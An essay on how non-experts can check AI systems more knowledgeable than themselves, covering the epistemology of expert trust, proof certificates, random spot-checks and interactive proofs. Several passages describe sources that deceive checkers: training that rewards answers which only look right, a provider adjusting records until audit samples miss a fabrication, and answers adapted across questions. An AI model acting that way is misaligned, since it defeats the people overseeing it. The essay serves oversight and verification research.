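# Checking Sources More Knowledgeable Than Oneself

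## The problem of judging an expert when you are not one

The novice/expert problem is how someone without knowledge of a field can judge whether a person who claims to have it really does, and whether to believe what that person says. Philosophers have discussed it since antiquity, mostly with doctors, scientists and court witnesses in mind. A user faces much the same problem with an AI system that knows far more than they do. In both cases, a checker wants to check the claims of a source, either a person or an AI system, that knows more than the checker does.

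A patient with a rare blood disorder asks an AI system whether she should change her medicine. The system recommends stopping one drug and starting another, gives a dose, cites two clinical trials, explains how her mutation alters the way her body handles the old drug, and predicts that her platelet count will recover within three weeks. Her doctor has never treated the disorder, and the pharmacist can confirm only that the dose is within the permitted range. She has until the end of the week to decide, which is not long enough to learn haematology, and putting the decision off means staying on the old drug. She cannot find out in time whether the recommendation is right. She can still look for reasons to think that the system does, or does not, tend to get such questions right, but philosophers disagree about whether someone in her position can have such reasons.

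### Plato's false doctor

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge that has only knowledge and its absence as its object. Socrates grants for the moment that such a science exists and asks what its owner could do with it. Medicine, he argues, differs from the other sciences in its subject, which is health and disease. Anyone who wants to test a doctor must therefore judge whether his words are true and his acts right in cases of health and disease, and only someone who knows medicine can do that. So the temperate man would have to be a doctor too, and in general a craftsman can recognise only his fellow craftsmen.

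Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit*, reads the passage as Socrates' attack on Critias's definition of temperance as a science only of science itself, and it would be a stretch to find a full theory of lay trust in it. But the argument hardly depends on that definition. It also applies to a patient, whose good general sense of what knowledge looks like will not tell her whether she is being offered sound medicine. On a corrected page in the commentary's *Errata*, Tsouna notes an irony in the opening scene. Critias had told the young Charmides that Socrates was a doctor, believing this to be a ruse, but if Socrates is right, Critias could not have known whether it was true.

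### Hardwig and blind trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layman can rationally believe what an expert believes, provided the layman has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for believing it. This holds even though the layman has not done the research, may lack the talent ever to do it, cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig himself believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, but he has no evidence of his own for either. If such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex culture would be too, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. Scientists depend on experts in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not say how the team had arrived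 at a given number in it.

B is rational to rely on A, but his reasons support only the thought that A knows what he is talking about. They add nothing to the case for p itself. B is also badly placed to confirm that A is competent. By asking the right questions he may expose a few of the more obvious quacks, but to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent he would generally have to know what doctors know, which is very nearly Socrates' conclusion. He can ask other physicians about the doctor, but then he depends on them too (B trusts C, who vouches for A). Hardwig concludes that a rational layman will usually defer, unless he has grounds to think the expert biased, lying or under pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layman must suspend belief or, where he cannot, settle the matter on some basis that Hardwig admits is not rational.

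The word "blind" comes from a second paper by Hardwig, published in 1991. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, explains that it means the reasons for a person's knowledge may include some that the person does not have, and only knows or justifiably believes that others have. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, prefers to call such trust groundless. On his reading of Hardwig, a layman who trusts the right expert gains knowledge but is lucky to have trusted well.

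### Goldman's reply

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) took up the case in which Hardwig had left the layman without a method, where two apparent experts contradict each other and a non-expert must choose between them. Goldman calls this person a novice, someone who has no opinions about the field, or too little confidence in them to rely on them in settling the dispute, and who lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to judge. The patient with the blood disorder is a novice in this sense, and so is an eminent lawyer who asks about a bridge.

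Goldman thinks the word "blind" concedes too much to the sceptic, since it suggests that a layperson can never be justified in trusting an expert. He also finds little help in the view he attributes to Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, that people have a default right to believe what others tell them. When two experts contradict each other, that right would cover what both of them say, and the novice cannot believe them both. Evidence about the speakers makes the difference. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He then loses that reason, although nothing he has seen shows that any particular description was wrong.

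A novice usually lacks some or all of an expert's reasons for a conclusion, judges poorly how strongly those reasons support it, and does not know the objections. The novice may still have other reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or has better reasons than a rival. Goldman says Hardwig gives this possibility too little attention, though "good reasons to believe that A has good reasons" is Hardwig's own formula from 1985. They actually disagree about where a novice could get such reasons. Hardwig thinks they come mostly from other experts, whose standing the novice cannot check either. Goldman thinks a novice can find some of them unaided, though not always and not easily. Levy doubts that novices can use them well without expertise of their own.

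Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, and does not claim that the list is complete:

1. Arguments: what each expert says in support of their own view and against the rival's.
2. Agreement: whether other apparent experts side with one of the two.
3. Appraisal by meta-experts: how people in a position to judge the experts' expertise rate them, including the degrees and credentials that they have conferred on them.
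4. Interests and biases: whether an expert has something to gain from one answer, or some other leaning that could distort it.
5. Track record: how often the expert's past answers have proved correct.

Goldman drew up his list for choosing between two rival experts. Someone who consults an AI system often has only one answer, and must judge whether the system is reliable enough on the subject to act on that answer. Comparison would not settle this, because the better of two sources can still be bad. This is why Goldman requires an expert both to surpass most people and to possess a substantial body of truths. In *Experts*, a chapter on what experts are and how laypeople can identify them, Grundmann adds that a reputation for expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an expert. An unrecognised genius lacks the reputation, and a charlatan has it without the competence.

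### Esoteric and exoteric claims, direct and indirect checks

The patient cannot settle the recommendation as a whole, but it contains many separate claims, and some are easier for her to judge than others. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one whose truth the novice can determine. A statement may be esoteric because the novice doesn't understand its vocabulary, or because she understands it but has no way to assess it. The difference matters for AI systems, which are good at restating technical answers in plain words. A plain restatement removes only the obstacle of vocabulary, so the patient may clearly understand the explanation of what her mutation does and still have no better idea whether it is accurate.

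A statement is esoteric only relative to a person and a time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. Similarly, an untrained person may not know which repair will fix a broken air conditioner or which treatment will cure an illness, but can often see afterwards that one worked. Socrates overlooked this when he assumed that only a doctor could judge whether a doctor's acts were right. A patient who gets better learns something about the treatment without learning medicine, although one recovery is weak evidence because people also recover untreated.

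The patient can already look up the two trials to check that they exist. She will be able to check the forecast about her platelets in three weeks, which is too late for this decision but not for the next one. She may never be able to check the account of her mutation.

Two kinds of check follow from this. A direct check settles the claim itself, as when she looks up a trial and finds that it exists. An indirect check gives evidence about the source's reliability, from which she infers how likely the claim is to be true. This inference can fail even when the evidence is good, because reliable sources make mistakes and a source may be reliable on one sort of question and very unreliable on a closely related one. Goldman uses "direct" and "indirect" more narrowly, for two ways in which an expert's argument can justify a listener. In the direct way, the listener is justified in accepting the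 premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, the listener notices how well the expert argues, infers superior expertise, and infers from the expertise that the conclusion is probably right. This is the same distinction, applied within the first item on his list. Everything on that list supplies indirect checks, except the arguments that a novice can follow and assess alone.

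Direct checks are still necessary, because a track record is useless unless someone has at some point found out whether the past answers were correct. Goldman relies heavily on such checks, arguing that once novices have verified a few experts by their results, they can extend some trust to people those experts trained or vouch for.

### When the source is an AI system

Goldman was writing about people. If the source is instead an AI system that exceeds every human in some domain, the checker's practical situation changes, whether or not the system counts as an authority in the full philosophical sense.

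Goldman separates the novice's problem from that of experts who appraise one another, which scientists solve partly by comparing a colleague's opinions with their own. On questions where the AI system is ahead of everyone, that method fails for specialists too. A patient may follow Hardwig's chain from her doctor to a haematologist to the world's leading authority on her disorder, but even that authority is a novice with respect to the system's best answers. Consulting the haematologist still helps, because far more of the system's claims are exoteric to the haematologist than to the patient, so the haematologist will catch errors that the patient would miss. However, no human is a meta-expert in Goldman's sense, someone competent to certify the source across the whole domain.

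AI makes second opinions easy to get, but many of them add little evidence. To show that the number of people who agree proves nothing by itself, Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that intellectually they are "merely his clones". This is an extreme case among human experts but an ordinary one among AI systems, since a user who puts the question to the same model in a second window is consulting a literal copy. Models from different companies are not copies, but their developers train them on overlapping text and sometimes on one another's outputs, so several of them can make the same mistake for the same reason.

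Developers commonly train AI systems using people's ratings of their answers. This pushes a system towards being right when the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but otherwise it may push the system towards whatever looks right to them. Raters are likely to struggle in a domain where the system exceeds every human. Goldman describes a human counterpart, the well-coached witness, whose polish makes him seem better informed than he is. But coaching is a familiar hazard, and a novice can often find out who is paying a human expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows the sponsor can discount the conclusions accordingly. An AI system has no consulting fees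 to disclose. Its nearest equivalent to an interest is whatever its training reinforced, which its user can rarely inspect. How strongly training pulls a given system towards persuasiveness is an empirical question, and the effect need not be large.

A checker can also test an AI system in ways that no human expert would allow. Goldman remarks that jurors have no opportunity to collect the track records of expert witnesses. Anyone who has questions with known answers can put thousands of them to an AI system, far more than a haematologist would agree to answer, and count the errors. The checker can also ask the same question again in a fresh conversation. A human witness can remember his earlier answer and stay consistent with it, but an AI system with any stored memory switched off has no access to what it said before. If a patient describes her case again and the recommendation reverses,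 she has reason to doubt it even if she knows no medicine.

She can also have the system make predictions that she can check against later results. Before she takes the first dose, for example, she might ask it to write down what platelet count it predicts after one week and after two, how confident it is, and which reading would show that the recommendation was a mistake. Human experts can do this too, but few will do it on request for every question, and the checker can't make them.

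All of these advantages are most useful for questions whose answers somebody can eventually learn. The drawbacks matter most for other questions, such as the account of the patient's mutation, where she has to infer how well the system is doing from how it did elsewhere.

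## Sorting claims by how they can be checked

The patient should separate the claims in the system's answer before checking it. "Two trials support the switch" contains at least three claims: that the trials exist, that they found what the system reports, and that their patients were similar enough to her for the findings to apply. She can settle the first on her phone and probably the second by reading the abstracts, but she may never settle the third. If she treats the sentence as a single claim, she may believe all of it once she finds the trials.

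Once she has separated the claims, she can sort them into five groups by the kind of check that each allows.

1. Claims that she can look up or recompute. The system may have worked out her dose by multiplying her weight by a number of milligrams per kilogram, and she can repeat the multiplication. A pass settles that claim and no other. The arithmetic can be right when the number of milligrams is wrong.
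2. Claims that come with a certificate, meaning something a weaker checker can verify mechanically. If a source announces that a very long number is not prime and supplies two factors, anyone with a computer can multiply them. A pass settles the claim, however the source found the factors and whatever its motives.
3. Claims that time or a trial will settle, such as Goldman's eclipse of 2130, or the advice that a certain repair will get a broken machine running. A pass establishes that the source was right at a time when the novice could not have known. Goldman adds that many such questions have an enormous number of possible answers. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, so a cure is unlikely to be a lucky guess. A correct yes-or-no forecast is much weaker evidence of expertise.
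4. Claims with testable consequences. If the patient's mutation slows the breakdown of the old drug, the concentration in her blood should be high for her dose, and a laboratory can measure it. A high reading makes the account more probable without settling it, because a kidney problem could produce the same reading. A normal reading would count heavily against the account.
5. Claims with none of these. Suppose she switches, and the system tells her that the old drug would have caused a serious bleed within five years. No observation of her will ever settle that, and she can only ask how reliable the system is on such matters.

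A checker can often move a claim to a different group by asking for more detail. The patient can ask which page of the trial report contains the result, or which blood test would come out differently if the account of her mutation were wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, argue that a user can accept an answer on the basis of such checks, without knowing how the model arrived at it. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. If she picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. She also needs to sample when there are too many claims to check them all. Asking the model for a clearer explanation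 may help her choose the next check, but the paper does not count it as evidence.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Solving a sudoku may take many abandoned attempts, but checking the finished grid only requires confirming that the printed digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on Jason Wei's website, includes sudoku among its examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. Factoring is a more extreme example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes asking someone to recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible.

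The checker can sometimes save work even without a certificate. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. To check a proposed answer C, the checker can use Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss. She picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After ten rounds, each with a new random list, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a thousand of passing them all. For n = 1,000, the ten rounds take about 30 million multiplications instead of a billion.

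NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a reasonably short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). If they are right, no future algorithm could close the gap between checking and finding answers to those problems.

### How far this holds

Jan Leike, who works on supervising AI systems, holds as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding the bugs in it, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, they can confirm it far more easily than find it themselves.

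John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition comes from people who have spent their time on problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to verify. Outside NP, the principle can fail. Anyone can write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

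Several commenters on the post point out that a customer need not accept an arbitrary program. If it is unclear whether a program halts, the customer can reject it and ask for a plainer one, or ask for a proof that it halts and reject any proof that is too hard to follow. The objection in the thread was that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems plain to the customer but is not. Security is the standard case, since the defender has to worry about every possible input when a single one is enough for an attack. A reply to this objection repeated Leike's point that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one.

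The two sides now agree about more than the post's title suggests. Showing a fault certifies the claim that it exists, but a claim that no fault exists usually has no certificate, and, as another commenter objected, a long run of confirmed and repaired faults does not provide one. The two sides still dispute whether a capable source could produce faults that a checker would fail to recognise even when someone pointed them out. One side cited jury trials, in which ordinary people often reach wrong verdicts although opposing lawyers attack each other's reasoning. The other cited a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, whose entries laypeople can recognise fairly quickly once someone shows them the trick. Neither is strong evidence about AI systems, because juries can go wrong for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the legal standard, and humans wrote the contest entries. In software,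 at least, someone who claims to have found a hole can settle the argument by breaking in through it. This demonstration is exoteric in the same way as Goldman's repaired machine.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to how easy checking generally is. If it is generally easy, people can safely delegate a great deal to systems more capable than they are. A novice can rely on checking much more when she can reject work she can't check. A customer who wants a program can insist on one she can check, because many different programs would be acceptable. But a patient has a particular disorder, and the best treatment may not be one whose evidence she can check.

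### A bridge and a policy forecast

When an engineer hands over a bridge design, a second engineer can look up the strength of the steel and recompute the stresses much faster than the first engineer designed the bridge. These checks don't prove that the bridge will stand, because that claim covers every load it will meet in a century, including loads nobody thought to list. Driving loaded lorries onto the finished bridge shows only that it carried those lorries on that day. An engineer could prove a theorem about a mathematical model of the bridge, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model matches the steel and the riverbed. A cautious client can send the design back and insist on a familiar type of bridge with generous safety margins.

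A policy forecast is harder to check. Suppose an adviser predicts that abolishing a tariff will raise employment by 50,000 within three years, compared with keeping it. If the government keeps the tariff, nobody ever tests the forecast. If it abolishes the tariff, everyone can see what employment is three years later but not what it would have been with the tariff, and economists will have to estimate the difference by methods that the novice can't assess. Anyone can produce such a forecast in a minute, so in this case checking is no easier than producing, as Wentworth's title says.

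### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics ought to be the best case for certificates. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could have issues.

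Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic from the axioms and from results already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how persuasive it sounds, so a dishonest source gains nothing from eloquence. Anyone relying on the proof still has to check for the keyword "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile, and for any extra axioms the writer may have added. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of a model's attempts at 100 conjectures, used that command to confirm that each main theorem rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

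A pass therefore shows that the formal statement is a theorem, but the kernel cannot check whether that statement means the same as the sentence in the paper's abstract. The two can easily differ. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero, so someone who forgets these conventions can correctly prove a theorem other than the one they intended. Writers also leave out conditions. In the study of 100 conjectures, an audit found that an early draft was missing a condition, which would have left a hypothesis with no content. Some of that study's theorems also assume geometric facts that Lean's main library, Mathlib, cannot yet express, and those proofs hold only if the assumptions are true.

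Such mistakes are common even among careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that mathematicians translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI systems then checked the translations and found mistakes in 11. In 7 other cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The mathematicians confirmed and fixed what the systems reported, which is an example of Leike's principle. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026.

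Still, a certificate greatly reduces what somebody has to read. One manuscript in the release is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. Other theorems depend on long chains of special definitions that a reader also has to check. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 items, of which a software tool picked out 14 for a person to compare with the intended mathematics. A novice can run the kernel but can't do this comparison. For the zeta theorem, she still needs a number theorist to check the nine lines, but not one who has mastered the 199 pages.

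A reader of the release also has to check what each result depends on. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can determine if any given equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) therefore lists separately, for each family, what exists in Lean, whether the formal statement is faithful, and whether the result depends on other OpenAI papers. For one family, its first survey found a faithful statement only for a special case.

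### A true theorem with a different proof

Even when a formal statement faithfully translates a claim, proving it does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. The theorem was true, but the Lean file did not support the argument the user had written.

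They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, which the company had released separately in September. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, but that result covers every possible text, and an expert can still read nine lines. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, if its statement is faithful, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in her own work can't, because the Lean code doesn't verify that lemma.

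### What mathematicians have confirmed

The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for research mathematics. On 10 October they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, although someone outside OpenAI had re-run the check on the zeta result.

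Understanding lags much further behind. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was fairly sure of the proof because it has a Lean certificate, but that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture and found much of the manuscript unclear.

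The newest report, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, came out after a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society on 29 October. Hansen thinks the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. OpenAI had also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It was withholding the proof until a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so at the time of the report outsiders had no statement, argument or certificate to check.

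## Spot-checking a sample of claims

Suppose the patient sees a haematologist, who asks the same AI system to review everything published on the disorder. The system returns 1,000 statements, each with a reference. Comparing one statement with the paper it cites takes her about ten minutes, so checking all 1,000 would take more than four weeks of full-time work. She can instead check a random sample and estimate how common errors are in the rest. If she checks 59 statements, which takes about ten hours, and finds nothing wrong, she has good evidence that fewer than 5% of the 1,000 are wrong, but almost no evidence that all of them are right.

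### Drawing the sample

The sample is only informative if the source can't predict or influence which items the checker will look at. The haematologist can arrange this as follows:

1. Write down the complete list of checkable items, here the 1,000 statements.
2. Decide how many items to draw and how many errors to tolerate.
3. Make the source commit to its answers, by saving a copy that it cannot change.
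4. Draw the items at random, and not before this point.
5. Compare each drawn item with a record that does not come from the source.

The checker should list the claims herself. A source that decides what counts as a claim can add hundreds of safe statements, such as that haemoglobin carries oxygen, and so lower the share of errors. The sample also gives no direct evidence about claims she left off the list because nobody can check them, so applying the result to those requires a further argument.

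A checker who sets no rule before she sees the results will be tempted to dismiss an error as trivial, or to keep drawing claims until the error rate looks acceptable. Checking a fixed percentage of the claims is a poor rule. Election audits that recount a fixed percentage of ballots do not keep the risk of confirming a wrong result below any chosen level, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). If 5% of items are wrong, checking 1% of a list of 1,000 finds an error about 40% of the time, while checking 1% of a list of 100,000 is practically certain to find one.

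She also needs a new sample whenever the source revises its work. If she reports the errors she found and the source corrects them, the same 59 statements will pass, but the other 941 may be no better than before. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which concerns software that shortlists items from a large collection, gives guarantees only if the designers finalized the software before seeing the audit results.

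Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, show why the sample must be drawn after the source has committed to its claims, and by a method the source does not control. In their example, a company runs a language model for customers and must prove that it ran the model it advertised. The company records the intermediate results of the computation in chunks and proves that a sample of the chunks is correct. If a public formula derives the sample from the company's own records, the company can fabricate a result, see which chunks the formula selects, and keep altering the records slightly until the sample misses the fabrication. On GPT-2, a small model, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a source with errors in 5% of its items would need about 21 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second, to find a sample of 59 that avoided them all. Lim and Yong propose accepting only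 one set of records per request, then drawing the sample using a random number that the company does not control.

Election officials have the same worry. Colorado chooses the ballots for its audits by publicly rolling ten-sided dice 20 times and feeding the result to a random-number generator. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards, but nobody can predict the result before the dice are rolled. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), which recommends this method, warns that an adversary who knew the dice rolls before officials had fixed the order of the ballots might arrange the ballots so that the audited ones supported a dishonest result.

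Saving a file commits the source to its written review, but not to its later answers. If the haematologist asks about statement 14 and then about statement 600, the system can shape its second answer to fit the first. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose saving the AI system's state, asking one question, and restoring the saved state before asking the next, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. This would be impossible with a human witness, and it fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the checker does not restore. A user can approximate the method in an ordinary chat by switching off any stored memory and going back to the same point in the conversation before each question.

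Checking whatever looks suspicious is a good way to find errors, but not to estimate how many there are. People tend to look up claims that are striking or that they half know. If the raters who scored a system's answers during training did the same, training may have removed errors mostly from the kinds of claims people check. This can happen even if the system doesn't aim to deceive. A random sample gives every claim the same chance of being checked, whether obscure or striking, so it can be used to estimate the number of errors wherever they are.

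The haematologist should open the paper itself instead of asking the system what the paper says, because the system could back up a false statement with a false quotation. If she can't find the paper, she should count the item as an error. Otherwise the system would score better by citing papers that nobody can trace.

### How many items to check

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 statements, or 5%, are wrong. A randomly drawn statement is correct with probability 0.95, and n such statements are all correct with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the haematologist needs the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. This n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, so she needs 59 draws. This assumes she might draw the same statement more than once. If she avoids repeats, 57 are enough.

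Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of draws is roughly 3 divided by the error rate she wants to detect, or about 30 for 10%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The number hardly depends on the length of the review, so 59 draws would work as well for a million statements. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses this to audit companies that may serve billions of requests a day. In its example, a company cheats on 10% of requests and the available test detects only 1% of the bad ones. Each audited request then has a 0.001 probability of exposing the company, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it.

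Checkers sometimes miss errors. If the haematologist recognises 90% of errors, she has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance of finding one on each draw, and she needs 66 draws. If she recognises only half, she needs 119. More draws can make up for occasional lapses, but not for a kind of error she never recognises.

If 5% or more of the statements were wrong, she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 59. A clean sample does not mean there is a 95% chance that fewer than 5% of the statements are wrong, because that chance also depends on how common she expected errors to be. If she finds six errors instead of none, her best estimate is that about a tenth of the review is wrong, and she can reject it.

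Error rates of this size are realistic. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports results from a leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a given document. On 22 October 2026, the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Sampling should quickly find problems this common.

### A single fatal error

If only one of the 1,000 statements is wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including it. The haematologist would have to check 950 statements for a 95% chance of finding it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about tampering with a language model's files. In the format the paper studies, a model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of data, and someone checking blocks at random would have to recompute nearly all of them to be confident of finding a single altered one.

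In some settings, one error is enough to cause harm. *GauntletScore* cites a California appeals court that sanctioned an attorney $5,000 for citing a case that does not exist. If the brief had cited 40 cases, looking up five at random would have had only a one-in-eight chance of finding the false one. Looking up all 40 would have been much safer and would have taken an afternoon.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how a clean sample becomes weaker evidence as a text gets longer. They assume that half of all texts contain no false claims and half contain two, and that a reader checks five claims at random. A text with two false claims passes this check 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. A pass therefore raises the reader's confidence that the text is clean from 50% to 82% for the short text, but only to 53% for the long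 one. To be 80% confident, she must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. Simulations on claims from two fact-checking datasets matched the formula, but they assumed a checker who makes no mistakes and used no real AI-written reviews. The problem is probably worse in practice, because long texts are more likely to contain an error, while the calculation gives texts of every length the same chance of being clean.

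The haematologist can therefore rely on a clean sample when she wants a general picture of the literature, but not when she is about to act on a particular statement. If she plans to prescribe the dose in statement 412, she should check it. She can check every statement the treatment depends on and sample the rest.

Sampling is enough by itself when a few mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion. A risk-limiting audit of an election compares random paper ballots with the reported result until the evidence is strong enough or officials have recounted every ballot. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) explains that such an audit confirms the winner and not the exact tally, so it will approve a result with counting errors too small to change who won. Sampling is not enough for a long mathematical proof, because one false step can invalidate it.

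### Questioning a source that adapts

Besides sampling from a fixed text, the checker can ask a source random questions. Suppose a wine taster claims that two wines are different, but the checker can't taste any difference. She tosses a coin to choose one, pours a glass where the taster can't see, and asks which wine it is. She does this ten times. If the wines are identical, the taster can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting every glass right. Ten correct answers would therefore let the checker be confident that the wines differ, even though she still can't taste the difference.

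This is an informal example of an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A powerful source, called the prover, tries to convince a weaker checker, called the verifier, that a claim is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however clever, may have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Theorists later proved that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an impractically long time. Most theorists believe that these include many problems outside NP, the class of problems with short certificates.

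Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to a person questioning a language model. The person starts with an evidence value of 1. In each round, she runs a check that a false claim would pass with probability at most q, however the model replies. If the claim passes, she divides the evidence value by q, which increases it. If it fails, she rejects the claim. She accepts the claim once the value reaches a threshold she set beforehand, such as 20, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

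With a threshold of 20, she accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time. When the claim is false, the evidence value does not grow on average, because the gain from a pass at most offsets the chance of dropping to zero. The value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The 5% limit holds even if the model adapts its replies to every earlier question, provided that each new check still has the stated chance of exposing a false claim. The haematologist's 59 draws fit the same rule, since with q = 0.95 the value reaches 20 on the 59th pass.

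The main example is a conference schedule. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements. Each session's speakers and room must be available, which gives 10 requirements. The two sessions in each of the 45 possible pairs must not need the same room or the same speaker at once, which gives another 90. The organiser lists the requirements before the conversation begins, and in each round she asks the model for the entries behind one of them, chosen at random. If only one requirement is broken, she has a 1/100 chance of drawing it in each round. If she also carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, q is 0.991, and she needs 332 passes to reach the 20 required to accept. An organiser with time for only 20 rounds can never accept, even if the schedule is perfect.

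That figure is so high partly because the organiser may draw the same requirement more than once. If she makes no mistakes, checking all 100 requirements once settles the question, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and checking 95 different ones would find a single conflict 95% of the time. The protocol is more useful when each check has a large chance of exposing a false claim.

The organiser can follow up on suspicious replies without losing the guarantee if she mixes in random questions at a rate fixed in advance and the model cannot distinguish them from her follow-ups. She needs the random questions because the model's replies may steer her towards harmless ones. The follow-ups add no guaranteed evidence, so if only a fifth of her questions are random, she needs 1,663 passes instead of 332.

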